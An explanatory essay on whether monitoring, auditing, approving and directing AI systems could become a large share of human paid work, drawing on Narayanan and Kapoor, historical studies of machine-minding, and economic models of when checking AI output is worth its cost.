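# Human oversight of AI as an occupation: could monitoring, auditing, approving and directing machines become a large share of the work left to people?

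## What oversight work is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching, checking, authorising and steering AI systems while the systems carry out the task. Oversight work is paid work in which a person oversees what an AI system does or produces. Many of these systems now work as agents, which take a long series of steps towards a goal, such as repairing a program or settling an insurance claim, with little instruction. Someone is usually responsible for what an agent does, and their employer pays for the hours they spend overseeing it.

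In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a rising percentage of human jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. How plausible that is depends a good deal on what counts as control and what the percentage is measured against.

### Four kinds of oversight

Oversight work comes in four kinds. They differ in when the person acts and in how much machine activity a single human act covers.

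| Kind | Everyday example | When the person acts | AI actions covered by one human act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring**: watching a system while it runs, in order to step in when something goes wrong | A shop assistant follows a chatbot's live conversations and takes over when one goes badly | During | Everything the system does during the watch, perhaps hundreds of messages |
| **Auditing**: examining a system or a sample of its past output | A bookkeeper rechecks 50 of the 10,000 expense claims that an AI system settled last month | Before deployment, or afterwards at intervals | Thousands, since the verdict on the sample stands for the batch |
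| **Approving**: deciding on a single proposed action or output | An office worker reads an AI-drafted reply and presses "send" | Before the action takes effect | One, though many machine steps may lie behind it |
| **Directing**: setting a system's goals, limits and priorities, and revising them | A café owner tells an ordering agent never to run out of milk and to spend at most $500 a week | Before the run, and again at each revision | Every action until the next revision |

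If one in every hundred of the bookkeeper's claims is wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors about 60 percent of the time. Approving each claim would in principle catch every error, but it takes 200 times as many checks. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, treat human approval of every action as an extreme form of oversight. They argue that it usually destroys most of the benefit of automation, so that either the person starts approving actions without really checking them or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. Their objection is weaker when a firm requires approval only for some actions, such as payments above a certain sum.

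It is unclear whether directing machines counts as oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss "task specification" alongside control and leave open whether it is part of control. One good reason to include directing is that a spending limit set in advance restrains an agent at least as well as a later refusal. But including it makes any forecast that people will "mostly oversee machines" much easier to fulfil, because almost everyone who hands work to a machine tells it what to do.

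The kinds of oversight overlap in practice. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 41 student answers for each of two exercises, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often went through every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for points that the system had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or concentrating on borderline cases. Checking every grade before it counts is approving, while checking a selection is closer to auditing. The answers and instructions were the same for both, so a job description alone may not show which kind of oversight somebody does.

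### What oversight is not

Ordinary management is the management of people. A team leader whose staff use AI all day is still managing staff, and only the time she spends on the AI system's own behavior is oversight. Directing an agent is much like delegating to an employee and may well require the same talents, but an employee, unlike an agent, has a contract, a reputation and a share of the blame.

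Whether checking counts as quality control or AI oversight depends on who or what made the thing being checked. An editor who corrects a freelancer's product descriptions is doing quality control of human work. If the company replaces the freelancer with an AI system, the same editor making the same corrections is doing oversight. Some future growth in oversight work will therefore come from relabeling existing jobs, as people who already check human work start checking AI output instead.

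People who label training data supply examples for a later model to learn from, and no action of a running system depends on their answers. The distinction between labelling and oversight is less clear when they rate the output of a model already in use. That work is oversight if a rating can stop an answer or lead the company to withdraw the system, but it is labelling if the rating is used only in the next round of training.

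Oversight is hardest to distinguish from using AI as a tool. A writer who asks a chatbot for synonyms and picks one is still writing. If the machine would produce a finished piece of work, good or bad, even after the person left the room, then the machine was doing the task and the person was overseeing it. This test works well for monitoring, auditing and approving, but badly for directing, because no agent starts without a goal. Directing differs from tool use in degree, by how much the system does between instructions. Asking for one paragraph is tool use, while giving a system a standing order to run a firm's purchasing for a month is directing. Much daily use falls in between, so any count of oversight hours will involve judgement about what to include.

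### Three borderline cases

A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, reads its code and merges it into the version everyone uses. Her reading and merging are approving. The agent may have searched dozens of files and abandoned several fixes along the way, but she sees only the final code. A run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the final output is called an AI chain, and her approval covers every step in this one. If she dislikes the result and rewrites half of it, the rewriting is programming, so she can do both kinds of work in one afternoon.

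When a doctor signs a prescription that an AI system has written, whether the signing counts as oversight work depends on what happened beforehand. If the doctor examined the patient, chose the drug and let the system fill in the form, the doctor was using the system as a tool. If the system took the history and chose the drug, the doctor is approving its decision, which is oversight work. This is true even if the doctor signs without reading, because signing is still paid work on an AI output, whether or not the doctor exercises any control by doing it.

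The third person is a manager who gives an agent a goal and never looks at the steps. Setting the goal is directing, and it takes perhaps ten minutes. Directing also includes revising, but a manager who never looks at the steps has little basis for revising anything. It seems right to count only the ten minutes as oversight. By that count the manager spends almost no time on oversight, even though everything the agent does that month falls under the instruction.

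### Task, job and occupation

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice. For larger units, labour statisticians use definitions from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. Statisticians sort jobs into occupations by the level and specialisation of skill each job needs.

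A job is a bundle of tasks, so it can continue after machines take over the best-known one. Narayanan and Kapoor use an example from the sociologist Karen Levy. Besides driving, truck drivers monitor the temperature of refrigerated freight, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, load and unload, and deal with customers and paperwork. Levy expects most of this work to be harder to automate than motorway driving.

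Oversight can become a large part of working life without becoming anybody's occupation. If a hundred nurses, loan officers and programmers each spent 30 percent of their hours overseeing AI, a census would record no overseers. If 30 of them did nothing but oversight and the other 70 did none, the total hours of oversight would be the same, but the census might show a new occupation. Even then, the 30 jobs would have to be similar, and checking AI-written drug orders requires quite different knowledge from checking AI-written code.

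*What is the future of work?*, a June 2026 World Economic Forum article by Ono, who runs a company, describes an "AI work architect", who decides what to delegate to an AI system and within what limits, and an "AI steward", who accepts, modifies or rejects the system's output. Ono says these may become dedicated roles or duties within existing jobs, but gives no figures for either possibility.

Watching machines has become an occupation before. The ILO's classification of occupations divides process control technicians by the type of plant they operate, with separate entries for power stations, water treatment plants, chemical works and oil refineries. If AI oversight is classified the same way, it may appear in the statistics as many small occupations, each named after the field in which the system works.

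### The machine-minder before AI

The idea that machines would turn workers into watchers is older than computers. In an 1858 notebook, published in the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), Karl Marx wrote that the human being was coming to stand beside production as its "watchman and regulator" rather than its chief actor. In other pages of the same notebooks, published separately as *The Fragment on Machines* (online edition, 2019), the worker merely passes on the machine's action to the raw material, "supervises it and guards against interruptions", and the movement of the machinery governs what the worker does. Marx also expected direct labour to become a smaller and subordinate, though still indispensable, part of production, so he was not predicting plentiful work for watchmen. Michael Heinrich argues in *The 'Fragment on Machines'* that Marx later overcame the misconceptions behind these pages,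 and that the first volume of *Capital* implicitly criticises them.

In 1895 the French historian Georges d'Avenel watched a printing worker lean on the frame of a press, tighten a nut, add a little oil and go back to standing still. He called this typical of modern work. The sociologists Rot and Vatin (2016) quote him in *Surveiller les flux, contrôler les hommes*, a study of chemical and nuclear plants. They see in this a puzzle that occupied sociologists of work from the late 1940s onwards. Such a worker seems to be paid for doing nothing, but the job is to make sure that production is still running as it should. William Foote Whyte published one of the first studies of this kind of work, at an oil refinery, in 1956. Pierre Naville in France and Robert Blauner in the United States then argued over whether automation would free workers or alienate them in new ways. In his dissertation,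 Jon Shepard compared car-industry craftsmen, assembly-line workers and refinery "monitors". He reasoned that monitors had less fragmented work than assembly-line workers because each was responsible for a larger share of the process.

A case study of one American refinery in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960) provides the most useful numbers. Between 1948 and 1956, the refinery replaced old stills, which crews had to shut down and clean every three days, with continuous units that regulated their own temperature, pressure and flow. The amount of crude oil it processed rose by 57 percent, while total employment went from 663 to 661. The men who ran the units now spent more of their time reading instruments and less operating controls by hand. The refinery created no new job classifications for them, so they remained stillmen, operators and helpers. The crew that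 cleaned out coke shrank from 83 to 21, and about 40 percent of hourly workers were in maintenance, repairing the plant and its growing stock of instruments. Monitoring thus grew within existing jobs, and the highly automatic plant still needed many workers for other tasks. The refinery had a strong union contract, and the Bureau warned against generalizing from it to the whole industry.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) identified two duties left to the operators of automated systems. They monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it is not, they take over or call someone more experienced. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Economists would call this a residual occupation, made up of the work left to people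 after machines have taken what they do more cheaply.

### Three different shares

Statements that oversight will be "most of the work" can refer to at least three quantities:

- oversight hours as a share of all human working hours;
- human oversight as a share of all work done by people and machines together;
- the income that oversight earns as a share of national income.

A hypothetical economy shows how much measures of oversight's share of work can differ. People work 100 hours, 60 of them on oversight at $10 an hour. AI systems do work that would take people another 900 hours, and national income is $2,000. Then AI output grows tenfold, the overseers' wage doubles and national income rises to $10,000 at constant prices, while human hours stay the same. Oversight still takes up 60% of human hours, but it falls from 6% to about 0.7% of all work, measured in the hours people would need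 to do it, and from 30% to 12% of national income.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight as a share of human hours | 60% | 60% |
| Human oversight as a share of all work | 6% | 0.7% |
| Oversight income as a share of national income | 30% | 12% |

The overseers are paid twice as much as before but receive a much smaller part of what the economy produces. Their income is part of the labour share, the portion of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, including computing power. The middle row is the least reliable of the three because it needs a common unit for human and machine work. The obvious unit is the hours a person would have needed, but it loses its meaning when a system reads a million documents that nobody would have paid a person to read.

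The prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay concerns what people do in their jobs, so it belongs in the top row. Marx's remark about the shrinking proportion of direct labour is nearer to the middle row, and both could come true at once. None of the three shares measures how many people work. If human hours in the invented economy fell from 100 to 10, and oversight hours fell from 60 to 9, oversight's share of human work would still rise from 60 to 90 percent.

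## The argument that oversight will be most of the work left

The case for expecting people to work mainly as overseers has four premises:

1. Machines will execute a growing share of tasks.
2. Their output will still need checking and steering.
3. Machines cannot do all of that checking and steering.
4. The amount left for people will be large enough to employ many of them.

If all four premises are true, oversight should become a major share of human work, provided that no other kind of paid work grows much faster, an assumption missing from the list. Suppose that overseeing AI comes to employ a great many people, one worker in ten, while nursing, teaching and entertaining come to employ six in ten. All four premises would hold, but oversight would still be a minor part of working life.

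### The prediction from factory work

Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay in April 2025. They expected readers to find it radical, but argue that the content of work has changed almost completely once before. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual labour. As machines took over manual tasks, people devised many ways of controlling the machines. Factory workers now monitor automated lines, program robots, run quality checks, respond to breakdowns and do tasks that need more dexterity or thought than machines have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mental work to change in the same way. People would work at the boundaries between AI systems, specifying what each should do and overseeing the results. Firms will be tempted to remove these boundaries and let AI do whole projects alone, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the added safety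 risk will deter them.

Narayanan repeated the forecast in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers. In the published text, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he compares the knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work before AI, and says it is the only part that AI is shrinking.

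If that estimate is correct, many engineers could keep their jobs. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, each product would still take two thirds of the hours it took before, so demand for software would have to grow by only half to keep every engineer employed. The estimate gives less support to the claim that oversight will be most of the work left. Engineers talked to customers and maintained old systems long before AI, and continuing to do so is not overseeing AI. Specifying an agent's task and studying its code before release count as oversight, but Narayanan does not estimate how much of the remaining two thirds they take up.

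Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive the change, with support from regulation, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, pulled ahead, while Cruise headed for closure and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to these outcomes. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so regulation was partly responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries, including meatpacking and steamboats, in which firms competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Without regulation, firms seem likely to pay for oversight mainly where they suffer from the errors themselves.

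Even a firm that does suffer from errors will choose the cheapest way to make its AI reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor name many controls that need little human attention once someone has built them: circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, strict limits on what it can access, mathematical proofs that code meets its specification, and AI models that judge proposed actions. They also reject the form of oversight that would employ the most people, human approval of every action. This leaves a tension in their view, because improving the other controls makes it easier to believe that people can keep AI in check but harder to believe that doing so will occupy much of the workforce.

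### What the prediction assumes about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are wrong, an overseer could end up like a person paired with a chess program, who can hardly do better than accept its moves and so adds nothing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that few real tasks resemble chess. They think that in many fields events are partly random and trained people already perform close to the best possible level. As two tests of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

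In the 2026 keynote Narayanan drew instead on weather forecasting and medicine. No system, however intelligent, could predict the exact weather a year ahead, and clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. Limits like these would stop machines from far outperforming people, which would help people keep control because an overseer could still judge what a system was doing. But the limits don't create jobs by themselves. A firm has little reason to hire a team of experts to forecast elections if an AI system does it as well at a hundredth of the cost.

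Narayanan's tests of reliability are more useful evidence. An agent that completes 70 percent of its tasks may fail on the same 30 out of 100 every time, or it may have a 30 percent chance of failing on any task. In the first case, a firm can give the agent the 70 tasks it does well and mostly stop checking its work. In the second, someone has to check all 100. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and AI as Normal Technology reports that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good support for premise 2 for now, but the extra checking is needed only while agents remain unreliable, and Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will improve.

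In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits the assumption but supports it only weakly, because the experiment tested agents working alone rather than comparing them with people who have AI to help them. Kapoor and his colleagues also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so a rejection in 2026 is weak evidence about 2030. The assumption looks weakest in fields such as mathematics and coding, where progress has been fastest, but those fields may need fewer human checkers anyway because computers can often check the answers.

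Narayanan put the assumption differently in the keynote. He described a race between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone, and said he thought people could ensure they won it if they worked hard on policy and politics. He made an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, though he doubted it would suddenly put everyone out of work. Because his forecast depends on winning a political fight, it is less certain than one that depends on the limits of machines.

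### Did minding machines become most of the work?

The analogy holds up fairly well inside factories but not across the economy. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent today. Machines helped farms produce far more food, but people can eat only so much, so the displaced workers moved into manufacturing and then into services, and few became supervisors of farm machines.

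Manufacturing employment later rose and fell too. It accounted for roughly a third of American non-farm jobs in the early 1950s and accounts for about 8 percent now. Even if all manufacturing workers today only minded machines, they would be a small part of American employment. At the refinery that the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied in the 1950s, output grew but the workforce did not. When demand for a product grows more slowly than the output each minder can look after, the number of minders falls.

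The early factories are an even worse precedent. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on AI and skill, MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson write that factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving after 1815 and left people with the simple, gruelling work of feeding the machines. Working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that factory workers were able to move into services because machines could not yet do service work. AI may spread through offices, hospitals and schools at the same time, and the work of overseeing it might spread with it. But their forecast would then depend on AI being unlike factory machinery, so the history of factories could no longer support it.

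### Checking as knowing what people want

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, made a similar forecast in 2026 for a different reason. He starts from the large volume of work that people can now produce with AI. An employee can generate a polished report in minutes, and a colleague then has to work out whether it is any good. Much of that checking is now a search for mistakes. Smith argues that as AI makes fewer mistakes, checkers will increasingly ask whether the output is what the person or company wanted. He therefore thinks checking is becoming harder to distinguish from alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match those of the people it works for.

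Smith thinks people will always have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want, meaning it is the work they give up the least to do, even if machines are better at everything else. He doubts that AI can take over oversight, because a second model checking the first would have its own biases and goals, and somebody would still have to check the last model. He expects that in 10 or 20 years people's main productive function will be keeping autonomous systems on task.

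This is a better argument for premise 3 than the one from factories, because it does not depend on AI making obvious mistakes. It is much less convincing on premise 4. Smith expects plenty of such work because the more people ask of AI, the more small misunderstandings there will be to correct. He thinks this could even bring a hiring boom for capable middle managers. But he compares the overseer to a mother who looks in every thirty minutes to check that her brilliant son is doing his homework. If each check takes a minute, one person could oversee thirty AIs. Whether oversight employs many people depends on whether the need for checks grows faster than the number one person can handle.

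Steering AI systems towards what people want is paid work only when someone does it for an employer or a client. A woman who tells her household agent to cook less pasta is also steering an AI system, but nobody will pay her for it.

### Work that people value because a person does it

Imas expects the lasting jobs to be in what he calls the relational sector, where part of a service's value comes from having a human provide it. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, tailors and live performers. He considers monitoring AI systems a "transitional" role. When automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people have more money to spare, and they spend it on things for which demand grows faster than income. In *What will be scarce?* he cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about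 a quarter to changing prices.

Imas also has experimental evidence that human involvement adds value. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For AI-generated prints, the increase was 21 percent. Art prints are very different from nursing, though. Imas notes that relational fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans, but many of them have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work. The employment figure therefore doesn't measure how many customers would pay extra for a person once a machine could do the work equally well.

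Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what remains, but that consensus seems premature. Smith points out that many people pay extra for a driverless Waymo to avoid sitting with a driver. In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors kept giving them new things to buy. Against this line of argument, Imas says that machine-made goods displaced craftsmen while most households were still short of money, and that richer households may choose differently. He accepts that labour's share of income may well fall.

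A job can also combine relational work with oversight. A nurse whom patients value for her company may spend an hour a day approving drug orders that an AI system has written. Imas could be right about which occupations survive, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that oversight will take up a growing part of the work in them.

### New kinds of expertise

Autor and Thompson doubt that anybody can name the jobs of the future. About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and few farmers in 1900 could have imagined them. In one of their two scenarios, AI creates demand for new skills in the same way. They mention guiding AI systems and interpreting their output as possible new work, which would make oversight one speciality among many. But they also stress that AI can learn skills from examples without explicit rules. Past machines could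 not learn the new jobs they made possible, so the record since 1940 is a less reliable guide to the jobs AI will leave for people.

They also give a reason to doubt premise 4. Over about four decades, computers took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work. Wages rose 39 percent and employment fell 32 percent, because fewer people could do the harder work that remained. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job to computers, and their wages fell 13 percent while their numbers grew 175 percent. If checking AI output is the hard part of a job, oversight may end up paying well but employing few people. It could employ many people if checking is the easy part, but then it would probably pay badly.

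Human-machine teams may not last. For a short time in chess and Go, a person working with a program could beat either one alone, but the programs improved until a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service.

### Little paid work of any kind

In Autor and Thompson's other scenario, machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, and human labour loses its economic value. The blogger theahura (2026) treats this as the natural default in *AI is not a normal technology*, and sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, "including manage other AIs". Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings. Overseers would be easy to record, since every approval or rejection is already an example of the judgement a company would want to copy. Even if AI can do the overseeing,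 a law or a contract might still require a person.

Others expect some oversight work to survive but to employ few people. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about transformative AI (TAI), predicts that people will direct AI systems in plain English, but that far fewer people will be needed. Most would be senior staff with a high-level understanding of the whole system, and beginners would have little chance of being hired. Even these jobs may dwindle as customers get used to dealing with the AI directly.

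In a note written after he joined Google DeepMind, Imas observes that the abilities of AI agents have risen exponentially while the broader economy seems almost unchanged. He argues that coordination between agents is the ability to track. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to be at the boundaries between AI systems, but fewer people would be needed there if agents could coordinate well among themselves.

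*We Won't Be Missed*, a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, describes a future in which AI can do all useful work but computing power remains scarce (Fortune, 2026). The owners of that computing power may direct it to the work on which further progress depends. Large parts of the labour market might then stay as they are, because they are not important enough to automate. Average wages could be higher than before, while labour's relative role in the economy shrinks. Restrepo's examples of important work include reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Overseeing the most powerful AI systems would presumably count as such work, so it would be among the first jobs to be automated.

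### Which premise each camp denies

All of these forecasts could be right even if premises 1 and 2 are true, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to take decades to spread through the economy. The disagreement is over premises 3 and 4 and whether other paid work will grow faster.

| Forecast | What people would mostly do | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Imas | Work that customers value because a person does it | Premise 4 in the long run |
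| Autor and Thompson, new expertise | New specialities, some of which involve guiding AI | None of the four premises, only the assumption about other work |
| Autor and Thompson, no labour scarcity | Little paid work | Premise 3 |
| theahura | Little paid work | Premise 3 |
| *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* | For a few senior people, directing AI | Premise 4, and perhaps premise 3 later |
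| Restrepo, as reported by Fortune | Existing jobs that are not worth automating | Premise 3, at least for the most important oversight |

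## When checking a machine's work is worth its cost

AI output can need checking without anybody being willing to pay for the check. For an employer, a check is worth making when

error probability × catch rate × loss per error > hourly wage × time per check.

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the checker detects and stops. The right-hand side is the verification cost, the human time and money needed to tell whether an output is acceptable.

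Suppose an AI system settles insurance claims and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Each wrong settlement costs the insurer $1,000, and a checker catches 80 percent of them. A check then saves $8 on average. If it takes six minutes and the checker earns $30 an hour, it costs $3, so the insurer should pay for it. With a catch rate of 10 percent, the same check saves only $1 and the insurer drops it. The break-even catch rate is 30 percent, so checkers' jobs can depend on how alert they stay.

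Better AI can also make checks cost more than they save. If the error rate falls to 0.3 percent, the good checker saves $2.40 per claim, less than the $3 the check costs. Sending the system more claims of the same size would not help, because each check would still lose money, but if the claims were bigger and each error cost $10,000, the check would save $24. As AI becomes more reliable, then, human checking survives mainly where firms also give the AI riskier work.

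The rule is a simplification. If correcting a caught error costs $200, the first check is worth $6.40 rather than $8, and a checker who rejects good work adds further costs. But a check may also reveal a fault that affects thousands of other claims, which would make it worth far more than under the rule.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

An employer can save money by checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 claims with ten errors among them, and the AI system reports how confident it is in each settlement. If nine of the ten errors are in the less confident half, a check there saves $14.40 on average, while a check in the other half saves $1.60. The insurer should check only the 500 claims in the less confident half.

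In *The Checking Problem*, independent researcher Ahuja (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's work a person must review to leave errors in no more than 1 percent of items. Ahuja ran six document tasks typical of regulated finance, such as screening names against a list and reconciling account balances, on four AI models. When the tool gave no sign of its confidence, a person had to review every item. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing review fell to 49 percent. Having the tool recheck its own answers reduced the share to 44 percent but took nearly twice as long.

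The tools that stated their confidence stayed within the error limit in 17 of 20 cases, and those that also rechecked themselves did so in 16, too small a difference to rank them. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Halving human review is therefore plausible for routine extraction and screening, but the result is a poor guide to work that involves more interpretation.

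Cheap sorting may later leave people less able to check a machine's work. The 2026 paper *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* shows that, under certain conditions, better routine checks lead an organisation to invest less in people's ability to check, even as its expected costs fall.

An employer also has to decide whether to use the machine at all. Ahuja argues that a tool is worth using even with full human review if checking the output costs much less than producing it, as when someone compares an extracted fee with the original document. If checking takes nearly as long as deciding, the tool isn't worth using. The employer may then keep a person doing the task, which leaves no AI output to oversee.

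### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

The most ambitious attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy comes from three business-school economists. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to verify, rather than intelligence, will limit what an economy gets from AI agents. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.)

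The model ranks tasks by how hard each is to automate. The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and accumulated knowledge. Firms find automation worthwhile when this cost is below the human wage. As computing power grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate, so machines can profitably do more of them.

The cost to verify a task has a different formula:

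cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the checker's experience.

A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because somebody remains responsible for an undetected error. Experience reduces this cost, since an expert can often judge an outcome before it arrives. A firm can afford verification when it costs less than the "verification budget", the most the firm will pay to check.

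These two costs determine what share of tasks is cheap to automate and what share people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is the first share minus the second. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions.

Tasks also fall into four zones according to the two costs. The table shows an invented economy of 100 tasks before and after computing power doubles. The leaking pipe is an added example, and the others follow cases that Catalini and colleagues discuss.

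| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example | Tasks before | Tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Finding a mathematical proof | 40 | 50 |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a program too large to audit line by line | 20 | 50 |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe | 10 | 0 |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Choosing which start-up to fund | 30 | 0 |

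In this example of 100 tasks, 60 are at first cheap enough to automate and 50 are affordable to verify, so the measurability gap is 10 percentage points. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task, which makes all 100 worth automating. Verification costs stay the same, so the gap widens to 50 points. The number of tasks that machines do with an affordable check rises from 40 to 50, but the number they do without one rises from 20 to 50.

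The gap is an imperfect measure of danger. It starts at 10 points even though 20 automated tasks cost too much to verify, because the 10 artisan tasks offset half of them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the number of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone drives the risk.

### What the model proves and what it assumes

Under the two cost formulas, every task becomes cheap to automate as computing power grows without limit. The verifiable share grows only until it reaches the share of tasks that people can afford to verify, and a bigger verification budget raises that ceiling.

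The key assumption is that computing power lowers the cost of doing work but not the cost of checking it. MIT Sloan's press release about the research, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), describes checking time as "fixed by biology", but the formula is less strict. In it, monitoring tools can reveal an error sooner, and training can add to a checker's experience. If such improvements came as fast as improvements in AI, the gap would not have to widen. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checking AI, but they assume that the two systems share blind spots and that the apparent saving is mostly false confidence.

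The claim that verification stays with people is also partly true by definition. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as running an automatic test on a program, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check as execution, so human verification includes only what machines cannot yet measure. This leaves open how much of today's checking would still count as human verification.

The formula combines the cost of reviewing work with the cost of being answerable for it, which an employer might want to separate. A partner in an investment firm may need only an afternoon to review an AI-written proposal, but could be answerable for it for ten years. The break-even rule would count the afternoon, whereas Catalini and colleagues count the ten years. Their method accounts fairly for responsibility, but it makes long-term tasks look almost impossible to verify even when they take little work to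 review. Their model also has no separate catch rate, so it in effect treats any affordable check as successful.

More experience can raise or lower the cost of checking a machine's work. In the core model the wage is fixed, so more experience makes verification cheaper, and losing the junior jobs in which people gain experience makes it more expensive. In a later extension, experts' pay rises faster with experience than their speed does. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns 2.8 times as much per hour, each check costs 40 percent more. Data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

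Catalini and colleagues do not choose their model's numbers to match a real economy. They take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they do not estimate how many tasks are in each zone today. Their warning that the gap is bound to widen therefore follows from their assumptions about costs, not from a measured trend.

Although the model emphasises human verification, it also gives less support than might be expected to the forecast of plentiful oversight work. In the Runaway Risk Zone, machines do the work and nobody pays for a check. In the Safe Industrial Zone, Catalini and colleagues expect AI both to produce and to verify, and they label the people there "displaced workers". Paid human checkers would be needed where machines cannot do the verification but failure would cost enough to justify an expert's wage. Catalini and colleagues suggest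 healthcare, financial services and defence, but nothing in the model implies that these jobs would be numerous.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Suppose the insurer bears only 30 percent of the cost of its errors, instead of all of it as before, and its customers bear the rest, perhaps because they rarely notice an underpayment. A check that was worth $8 to the insurer is now worth only $2.40. Over 1,000 claims, dropping the checks saves the insurer $3,000 in wages and costs it $2,400 in extra losses, so it is rational for the insurer to drop them. But its customers lose another $5,600, which leaves the insurer and its customers $5,000 worse off in total.

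Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unverified AI work a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning a cost that falls on people outside the decision. In their model, this harm grows with the amount of AI work, the share that nobody verifies, and the gap between what the systems do and what people want. A firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checks against the share of the harm it must pay for. The budget rises when the firm must pay for more of the harm or uses more AI, and falls when the AI is better aligned. If the firm pays for none of the harm, the budget drops to the minimum.

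Competition can make this worse. In the first example, a supplier who checks every output has to charge $3 more for each one. If buyers cannot tell checked from unchecked work, they have no reason to pay the difference, and careful suppliers lose business. Checks also produce knowledge that helps other firms, such as a record of how a system fails, but the firm that pays for the checks receives only part of that benefit.

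Liability can give the insurer a reason to hire the checker. If a court or regulator makes the insurer pay its customers' losses, the check is again worth $8 to it. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), slides for a town hall held by a California state senator, proposes liability for unchecked output as a way to make safety a competitive advantage. The threat of liability has to be credible, but a customer who never discovers the error will not sue, and a small firm cannot pay for losses larger than its assets.

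Insurance against AI errors encourages firms to check the AI's work only if the premium depends on whether they do. A $3 check reduces the expected loss per claim from $10 to $2. An underwriter who can see whether a firm checks could therefore charge it $8 less per claim for doing so. If the underwriter charges every firm the same, an insured firm saves nothing by checking and has less reason to do it than an uninsured one. Catalini and colleagues say that traditional insurers cannot price these risks well without detailed data on how the AI behaves.

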